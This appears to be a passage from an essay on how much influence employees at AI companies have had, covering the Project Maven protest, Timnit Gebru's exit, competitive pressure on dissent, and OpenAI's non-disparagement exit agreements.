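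The record of dissent at Google was also public. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The staff had influenced the company, which supported the hopes of people joining the labs. But the contract was tiny for Google, and the change did not last, since the company now lets the US military use its models for almost any purpose. In December 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. By the time Anthropic first raised money, the evidence suggested that staff could stop a side project but would find it much harder to oppose a technology central to a company's plans.

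Competition weakens dissent, which was also easy to foresee. A manager can tell anyone who objects that a rival will do the work anyway, and people who believe AGI is inevitable are already inclined to agree. Competition also makes it easier to leave, which could give cautious staff more power, but in November 2023 OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving to bring Altman back.

Outsiders could not have known about OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company, and that they could not disclose the agreement itself. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Because such agreements discouraged former employees from speaking critically, people deciding whether to join in 2021 or 2022 heard from satisfied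 employees and seldom from those who had given up.

After the story became public, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. The company's safety team had spent most of the previous year asking for computing power without success.
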